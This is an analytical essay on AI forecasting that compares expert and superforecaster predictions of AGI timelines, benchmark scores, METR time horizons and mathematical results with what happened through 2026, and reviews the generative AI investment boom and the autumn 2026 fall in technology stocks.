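The overall chance therefore passes 50% between 2050 and 2065, later than the 2047 that AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023. This is odd, since HLMI is harder in most respects. It includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The panel also answered two and a half years later, after more rapid progress. The later date may not mean that experts have become more pessimistic, because the two studies asked different people and combined their answers differently.

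The panel's question was also indirect, asking experts to estimate the chance that more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. This makes the question possible to settle, but if panelists are slow to recognize AGI, the dates will be too late. The wording can also mislead readers. The institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and its first report presented the average answer of 23% as if it were a probability. But an expert who is sure that 23% of panelists will choose that scenario thinks there is almost no chance that a majority will. The institute corrected the text after readers objected.

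Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it does arrive by then, which implies about a 40% chance by 2047. In a 2022 tournament, a group of about 30 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the tournament left the decision on whether AGI had arrived to the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead of a panel, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a doubling in four years.

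The panel's answers to a repeated question show a smaller shift. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expert's estimate rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the same people answered the same question, this is better evidence that people changed their minds than any comparison between the surveys of authors.

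Later waves covered other subjects. In the wave that ended on June 10, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The next wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about AI's possible benefits.

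### Who answers and who does not

Only 15% of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey responded, so answers from the rest could have changed its result a great deal. If respondents gave an average 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and nonrespondents would have given 30%, the average across everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 30, or 33%. Grace's team looked for signs of such a difference by comparing public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. The share of people in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and the share of women was 66% as large. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond.

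These gaps probably biased the HLMI date very little. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on people's answers. People with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, but Asian researchers were only slightly less likely to respond. The comparison cannot rule out differences in opinion that don't show up in public profiles.

People who choose to forecast AI usually expect human-level AI sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, two years later than their forecast a year earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 survey in which the median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. Volunteers like these may know the subject better than the average conference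 author, but people interested in the subject tend to expect it to matter soon, as they did at the AGI conferences of 2009 and 2011.

### Why laboratory leaders expect AGI sooner

The heads of leading AI companies have often spoken of human-level systems within a few years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found that the median expert on its panel expected significantly less progress than these company heads did. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since a company can announce AGI by a much lower standard than the panel's.

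Money is another likely reason. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped organize the AAAI report, told Live Science that the companies "cannot afford to admit they made a mistake" because they have to repay investors. That would explain why their leaders speak confidently in public, but many of them believed in AGI before there was much money in it. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 to pursue it, when most researchers avoided the subject. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start an AGI company.

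Leaders also see unreleased models and know how much computing power is on order. If inside knowledge were the main cause, people in industry should lean towards the leaders' view, but the institute found no systematic difference between the panel's industry professionals and its computer scientists, economists or policy specialists. This is weak evidence against that explanation because most people in industry do not work at the few companies with the strongest models.

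Many academics study methods that would matter less if scaling were enough to reach AGI. A professor who says that AGI needs new ideas is also making a case for the kind of research universities can still do. The 76% in AAAI's survey therefore came from a group with a stake in the answer, though, as with the companies, this does not make their judgment wrong.

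## 2015–2026: how forecasts of AI progress compared with events

Most of researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI are still in the future, so nobody can judge their accuracy yet. Narrower forecasts, about a test score, a product or a mathematical proof, can be checked sooner. Of those that could be checked since 2015, some predicted much faster progress than occurred and others much slower.

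### Self-driving cars by 2020

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) collected several predictions about self-driving cars and noted that none had come true. A 2015 headline in The Guardian read, "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver". In 2016 Business Insider predicted that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020, and several carmakers set the same year as their target. In 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that within a year there would be more than a million cars with full self-driving software.

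A limited form of the technology did exist by then. In October 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area. By 2026 people could buy such rides in several American cities, and Chinese companies ran similar services. But Waymo had only about 2,500 cars at the end of 2025, compared with the million Musk had promised for 2020, and they drove only in areas the company had already mapped. The forecasters were roughly right about when driverless cars would first carry the public, but they greatly overestimated how fast such cars would spread.

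### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blamed overconfidence about AI on four mistaken ideas about intelligence:

1. **Narrow ability leads by degrees to general ability.** Commentators described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Dreyfus had mocked the same reasoning with his comparison to a man climbing a tree to reach the moon.
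2. **Things that are easy for people are easy for machines, and hard things are hard.** In 2016 the deep learning researcher Andrew Ng wrote that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. But walking down a crowded sidewalk feels easy only because people are unaware of the perception and motor control it requires.
3. **A program has the ability its name suggests.** Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. He advised a programmer who had named a routine UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed that it understood. Names of tests can mislead in the same way. When models beat people on tests of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers read better than humans, although a model can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions.
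4. **Intelligence is all in the brain.** Many researchers assume that a computer with the brain's capacity and the right software would match a person. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that human thought depends on having a body and emotions.

The second fallacy fits self-driving cars well. Most driving feels effortless, so people underestimated how hard it would be to automate, especially in unusual situations that the training data did not cover. But Mitchell also listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. The fourth idea has held up better than Mitchell expected in one respect, because programs without bodies have since proved major theorems.

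All four fallacies can make people expect too much of AI, but only the second can also make them expect too little. Someone who believes that tasks hard for people are also hard for machines will expect AI to reach advanced mathematics late.

### Test scores and the mathematics olympiad

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which superforecasters predicted the best scores AI would reach by June 2022 on two tests, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from contests for strong high school students. The blog Planned Obsolescence compared the forecasts with the results.

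| Test | Best score when the test came out | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The superforecasters had considered a score above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress, though he believed he was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. The creators of MATH had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that larger models alone would not be enough.

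The 50% came from Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text, which wrote out its working before answering. Google published it in the last days of June. If the contest had closed a week earlier, the forecast for MATH would have been too high. The accuracy of a forecast of the best score over a single year depends heavily on when one laboratory publishes, so the miss is weaker evidence about the forecasters' skill than its size suggests. Steinhardt did much better the next year. The true scores for July 2023 fell close to the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st percentile for MATH and the 66th for MMLU.

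In a 2022 tournament, specialists and superforecasters estimated when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high school students. The specialists' median was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that their models had solved five of that year's six problems, enough for gold. Participants also underestimated spending. They expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100–180 million, a range that GPT-4 had reportedly already reached by 2023.

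Metaculus ran a tournament with cash prizes on a wider set of questions. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analyzed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. For each one, Prieto found where the true value fell within the range of the forecast. If forecasters have no bias, true values land about equally often in every tenth of the range.

The forecasts showed no sign of bias overall, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on test scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Prieto doubts that the last two are very informative about AI, because one measure of computing power tracked supercomputers that scientists mostly use for simulations, and counts of papers over six months depend on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also poor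 overall, only slightly more accurate than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely.

### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress over the following year. According to Epoch AI's review of the results, the 421 participants came mainly through the organizers' newsletter and social media. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, so the group expected far faster progress than researchers in general. Five of the questions were about test scores. OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model, around the time the survey opened, so the table uses o3's score as the starting score where it was higher.

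| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the score of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

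The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. This was much better than in 2021, although a group with average views about AI might have done worse.

Forecasts about AI's effects were less accurate. Participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Participants overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

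The survey's forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A standard score for such forecasts is the average squared distance from the outcome, where lower is better. For these three it is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone would get by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

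In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews, who as a journalist in 2015 dismissed worries about advanced AI, says he now trusts the people who expected rapid progress. One of his examples is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, when actual spending was heading for $650–700 billion. This is useful evidence that some bold forecasts were too cautious. But choosing forecasters after the results are in favors those who happened to be right, and Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists, as a case where such speculation went badly.

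### METR's time horizons

Tests such as MATH stop being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure without a fixed top score, the time horizon, in Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which this curve passes a chosen success rate.

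The curve can take the form

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two figures make k about 0.8, which implies success on roughly 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon was about 5.5 times as long as the 80% one, so anyone who compares one model's 50% figure with another's 80% figure will badly misjudge the progress between them.

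The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the 80% horizon in the April–May 2026 wave that also asked about AGI. The longest at the start was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians for the longest by the end of the year:

- Experts: 3.4 hours
- Superforecasters: 3.5 hours
- The public: 3 hours

On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. That figure already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of December and was close to the other two medians.

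The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months, METR's original estimate of the long-run rate. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. At that rate, the 80% horizon would have gone from 3 hours 6 minutes to 3.5 hours in under three weeks. The experts seem to have relied on a trend that was already out of date.

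Kinniment and colleagues also reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is nearly nine times the May figure, but the success rate is lower and the tasks are different, so models did not improve ninefold between May and November. If GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 still held, 27 hours at 50% would correspond to about 5 hours at 80%, though the ratio may well have changed.

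Forecasters have also overestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably strong arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short. In early 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours, about six months later than forecast.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leading model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is closer to her forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. The 12-hour estimate was also very uncertain,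 with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the original set had few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

Trends in time horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that several changes to the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in the measured human completion times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 27 hours could then really be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, but the doubling time would stay the same.

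Equal multiples in time horizon also do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated some of the early growth, but it cannot explain the rapid growth of 2026, when the best models were far beyond 30 minutes.

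A more serious doubt is whether time horizons describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons estimated from a general index of model ability were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's own update also found weaknesses. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

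### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

The largest errors in the 2023 survey of published AI researchers concerned advanced mathematics. For each task, Grace and colleagues asked about 250 respondents when a leading laboratory would be able to make AI do it within a year if it tried. The table compares three of the dates by which respondents gave this a 50% chance with the situation in early December 2026.

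| Task | 50% date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | No public demonstration |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2045 | Major proofs, but less evidence of choosing good questions |
| Solve a long-standing open problem without further human input | 2050 | Achieved in October 2026 |

The most famous result came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

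The Riemann proof does not quite meet the survey's wording, because Alpöge guided the approach until, in the mathematician's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). An algorithm for 3-SAT from the previous month fits better, because an internal Claude model found its core on October 16 with no human input. 3-SAT is the problem of whether a set of logical conditions with three terms each can all be true at once. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted computer scientists' long-held assumption that solving it takes exponential time. In December Anthropic also published a short paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces.

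The respondents' 50% date of 2050 still left some chance of the result by 2026. If the chance in each year, given no earlier success, were constant and the total reached 50% after 27 years, the total after three years would be 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%. The result was therefore surprising on their view, but one such surprise would be weak evidence of bias. However, the olympiad specialists and superforecasters had made the same kind of error a year earlier.

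The order of the survey's dates is harder to defend. Respondents expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, but AI solved one first. They seem to have judged how hard each task would be for AI by how hard it is for people, which is Mitchell's second fallacy. Grace and colleagues also noted that respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could do either kind of advanced mathematics, but the real gap cannot be nearly that long.

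### Whether the errors follow a pattern

AI may pass tests sooner than people expect but reach everyday use later. Self-driving cars, the 2021 test forecasts and the olympiad all fit this pattern. The 2025 survey does not, since its participants predicted test scores fairly well and underestimated sales by almost half. The eight-hour horizon that was not reached in August 2025 is another exception, as are the games in the 2016 survey of AI authors. Planned Obsolescence found that AI had advanced more slowly in games and robotics than those authors expected, and faster in language and programming.

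A better dividing line may be how easily someone can check an answer and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a program has only a 1% chance of finding a correct proof on each attempt. If a computer can recognize a correct proof, the program can still succeed, because 500 independent attempts have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of producing at least one. But a car that handles 99% of difficult situations safely is unfit for the road, because its chance of getting through 500 of them without a failure is less than 1% (0.99^500).

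Checkable answers also help in training, because a program can practice on millions of problems and learn from the attempts that work. This may explain why mathematics and programming improved so quickly. The high revenue from chatbots is also consistent with the importance of checking, since users can reject an answer before acting on it. Chatbot companies, unlike makers of self-driving cars, also do not have to build a car for each new customer. Being able to check answers does not explain the slow progress in games, where the score shows at once whether a program has done well.

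The size of the errors also depends on who made the forecasts and when. Steinhardt's second set of forecasts was far better than his first, and people who followed AI closely predicted most of the 2025 test scores well. Yet the panel's experts were still relying on an outdated growth rate in 2026. Forecasters who add a fixed correction for past surprises could overestimate progress when it slows. Those who expected an eight-hour horizon in 2025 overestimated progress in this way after a period of fast growth.

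## 2022–2026: the generative AI boom, its setbacks and the market fall

The generative AI boom began on November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Communications of the ACM recounts that the chatbot answered any question instantly, sounded equally confident whether it was right or wrong, and quickly attracted a huge number of users. Companies put far more money into AI than in any earlier boom. According to CFG, private investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, even though private investment in AI as a whole fell. In the first nine months of 2024, Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon spent nearly $170 billion on AI, 56% more than in the same months of 2023.

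### The reported slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had leveled off. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The reports relied mainly on what insiders said about unfinished models, and no company published measurements showing that the scaling laws had failed.

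Those laws already implied shrinking gains, since each tenfold increase in a model's size costs far more than the last and lowers the loss by less. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It stopped offering the model to developers that July, after releasing a cheaper one that did about as well on many tasks.

By then developers had another way to improve their models. In September 2024, two months before the slowdown reports, OpenAI had released an early version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Developers train such a model by having it attempt problems with checkable answers many times, writing out its working, and then adjusting its weights to make the kinds of working that led to correct answers more likely. They can improve the results by continuing this training or by letting the model write more before it answers. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics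 olympiad, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. The slowdown reports were probably right that one kind of scaling was yielding less, but they were a poor guide to how fast AI would improve.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1 and apparently cost much less to train. On January 27 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, because investors feared that this advance in AI meant developers would need fewer chips. It was the largest one-day loss of market value by any company up to then.

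### The reception of GPT-5 and the recovery

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and many users were disappointed. Some missed GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew the same day and soon restored for paying customers. A fault in the software that chose between faster and slower versions of the model also made GPT-5 seem weaker at first. Senator wrote that people had become more skeptical that scaling up current techniques would lead to AGI.

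GPT-5 was on the existing trend by METR's measure, though it disappointed people who had expected it to do much better. METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in mid-April. If horizons double every seven months, an hour and a half in April becomes about 2 hours 10 minutes by early August, when GPT-5 came out.

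Confidence recovered over the next year. Time horizons grew quickly in early 2026, and the companies' sales kept rising. In July, Kevin Warsh, the head of the US Federal Reserve, told other central bankers that the AI revolution was in its "first to second inning" (a baseball game has nine) (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers*). On October 6, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index dominated by technology companies, closed at a record high.

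### The claim that 95% of company pilots failed

AI shares fell in August 2025, soon after GPT-5 came out. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, named two supposed reasons. One was a remark by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI companies, although he meant start-ups whose shares the public cannot buy. The other was a report from NANDA, a project on AI agents at MIT.

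*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. The report was based on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced projects. The table shows the share of organizations that reached each stage with two kinds of tool.

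| Stage | Custom or task-specific tools | General chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 60% | 80% |
| Piloted | 20% | 50% |
| Successfully implemented | 5% | 40% |

The 95% consists of every organization outside the 5% in the last row, including the 80% that had never piloted a custom tool. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, pointed out that the success rate among those that had run a pilot was 5 out of 20, or 25%. The same calculation for general chatbots gives 80%. The press shares the blame for the error with Challapally and his colleagues, who themselves wrote of a "95% failure rate".

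They counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A project that broke even would have counted as a failure. They measured returns six months after the pilot, which they conceded may be too soon for complex systems. But Wiblin overstates the tools' success when he says that a quarter of custom applications rapidly turn a profit. Remarks about productivity also counted, and the percentages are of organizations, which may each have tried several applications.

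The sample was also very small. If the 5% comes from the 52 interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organizations. Three successes out of 52 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 16%, even assuming a random sample, which this was not. The report is also inconsistent, putting sales and marketing at about 50% of AI budgets in one passage and 70% in another. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) criticized the report for giving too little detail to trace the 95% figure. The report's conclusions also favored the kind of agent software that NANDA develops, although Kahn saw no sign that this had affected the results.

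Other surveys of company projects had found high failure rates without alarming investors. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini that 88% of AI pilots never reached production. By contrast, *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) cites an October 2025 report by the Wharton business school that 75% of enterprises were already seeing positive returns on generative AI. Such surveys depend on what managers say about their own projects and on how each survey defines success, so they cannot establish how often AI pays off. The NANDA report's figures on everyday use are more informative about how widely AI had spread. Employees at over 90% of the companies regularly used personal chatbots for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought subscriptions.

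### Gartner's placements from 2023 to 2026

Gartner moved generative AI from the peak to the trough of its hype cycle charts in two years. Before 2025, the charts' closest entry to today's AI agents was "multiagent systems", meaning groups of programs that work together.

| Year | Generative AI | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Peak of Inflated Expectations | Innovation Trigger (multiagent systems) |
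| 2024 | Just past the peak | Innovation Trigger (multiagent systems) |
| 2025 | Trough of Disillusionment | Peak of Inflated Expectations |
| 2026 | Trough of Disillusionment (AI as a whole) | Peak of Inflated Expectations |

Gartner (2025) announced the 2025 position of agents on the Hype Cycle, and State of AI records that of generative AI. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* gives the agents' position for 2026. The other 2026 entry comes from Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock, who said AI would be in the trough "throughout 2026", according to Kaohoon International's *Gartner Expects Worldwide AI Spending to Total $2.5 Trillion in 2026*.

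Most AI agents run on large language models, as chatbots do, so Gartner places the same technology both in the trough and at the peak, depending on the product. The trough also coincided with a boom in spending. In the same statement, Gartner forecast that AI spending would grow by 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. Lovelock seems to have used "disillusionment" to mean that businesses would buy AI features from their usual software suppliers instead of starting ambitious projects of their own. Outsiders also cannot easily reproduce Gartner's placements. After Gartner had moved generative AI past the peak, Senator described it as "just approaching the peak".

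### Capital spending

Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Most of this was for data centers and the chips inside them. The plans total as much as $740 billion, 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025.

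By late October 2026, these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is much larger than what they will spend on AI in the next few years. But the construction had already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning their capital spending exceeded the cash from their operations.

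The AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had revenue of about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025, or 7% of the four large companies' capital spending that year. This comparison makes the spending look worse than it was, because data centers last for years and also support advertising, cloud services and other products. Even so, spending on this scale could pay off only if sales kept growing very quickly.

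### The autumn fall of 2026

Investors were already nervous in September. On September 14 the Nasdaq dropped 147 points after AI executives called for slower development of the technology, which CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) described as a slump, although it amounted to little more than half a percent. The larger losses began in the last week of October, when Lang and Uberti (2026), in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, reported three pieces of bad news:

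- Alphabet's shares fell 13% in a day, their worst on record, after growth in search advertising slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI search mode.
- Amazon's free cash flow plunged, and its revenue was lower than analysts had expected.
- Intel's shares fell 29% in a day, also a record, after the company forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers. The AI boom had made memory chips, and therefore computers, more expensive.

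Alphabet's and Intel's problems came partly from heavy use of AI or heavy spending on it. These problems gave shareholders good reason to sell, but they do not suggest that the technology was failing.

On November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq fell 5.5% and ended nearly 12% below its October record. Nvidia lost 9% and its competitor Advanced Micro Devices 17%. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the Democrats' victory made investors expect tougher scrutiny of AI and delays in building data centers. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) said that voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centers. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-center capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm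 clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026).

The Nasdaq was only slightly lower a month later, but chip shares kept falling. The main index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Bank of America surveyed 169 investment managers between November 6 and 12. Stringham (2026) noted in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* that a record net 38% said companies were investing too much (the share answering "too much" minus the share answering "too little"). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) reported that 34% named an AI bubble as the greatest risk to the world economy, up from 23% in October.

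The managers were worried about AI but not about the wider economy. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) reports that only 3% predicted a recession. More managers still held an unusually large share of technology stocks than an unusually small one, but the gap had shrunk from 37 percentage points to 12 in a month. When asked where a credit crisis was most likely to start, 38% chose the bonds of the companies building AI data centers, which was the most common answer.

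On November 17 Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers supplied about 93% of it, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The result showed that the construction boom had not stopped, but it gave the managers little reason to drop their doubts, because much of Nvidia's revenue is the same capital spending they thought excessive. Whether that spending is justified depends on what the buyers later earn from the chips.

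### Senator's comparison with expert systems

Senator measured researchers' enthusiasm by counting papers at AAAI's main conference whose titles mentioned large language models. There was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The jump came in 2024 because researchers had submitted their papers for the 2023 conference before ChatGPT existed. In the early 1980s, by contrast, at most nine papers a year had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles.

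The two booms look more alike by share of titles than by raw counts, which exaggerate the difference because the conference is now many times larger. It accepted about 3,000 papers in 2025, so the 264 were about 9% of the total. At the sister conference for systems in actual use, 4 of the 9 papers on such systems in 2025 had language models in their titles. The highest share for expert systems was 8 of 21, in 1991.

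The difference in investment is much harder to explain away. Senator compares the roughly $1 billion that companies invested in expert systems in 1985 with the $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. Prices nearly tripled over that period, so the real increase was about 86-fold. Both booms needed special hardware. Small firms sold Lisp workstations mainly to research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies now make and buy AI chips.

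Senator describes three ways a boom can end:

- **Disillusionment.** Customers find that the technology cannot meet inflated expectations, companies shut down their projects, and research money dries up. Senator thinks this happened to expert systems.
- **Realism.** Enthusiasm fades slowly as people learn what the technology does well, and it becomes an ordinary part of larger systems.
- **Explosion.** The technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did.

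Senator hopes for realism and thinks it the most likely outcome, but does not rule out explosion. Each of the three endings covers both what happens to investors and what happens to the technology, and these can differ. Even expert systems ended partly in realism, because database makers adopted some of their methods. The internet is Senator's example of an explosion, yet many of its investors were ruined.

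### Railways and the internet

Railways in Britain and internet use in the United States both kept growing after share prices peaked. British railway shares peaked in 1845 and lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Over the same five years, the rail network grew from about 2,400 miles to more than 6,000, because companies finished many of the lines that investors had paid for at the peak. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not pass its old record until 2015. Meanwhile, the share of American adults who used the internet rose from about half to more than four-fifths. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, said at the meeting that Warsh addressed that the internet proved better than anyone had imagined, "but we still got the dotcom bubble".

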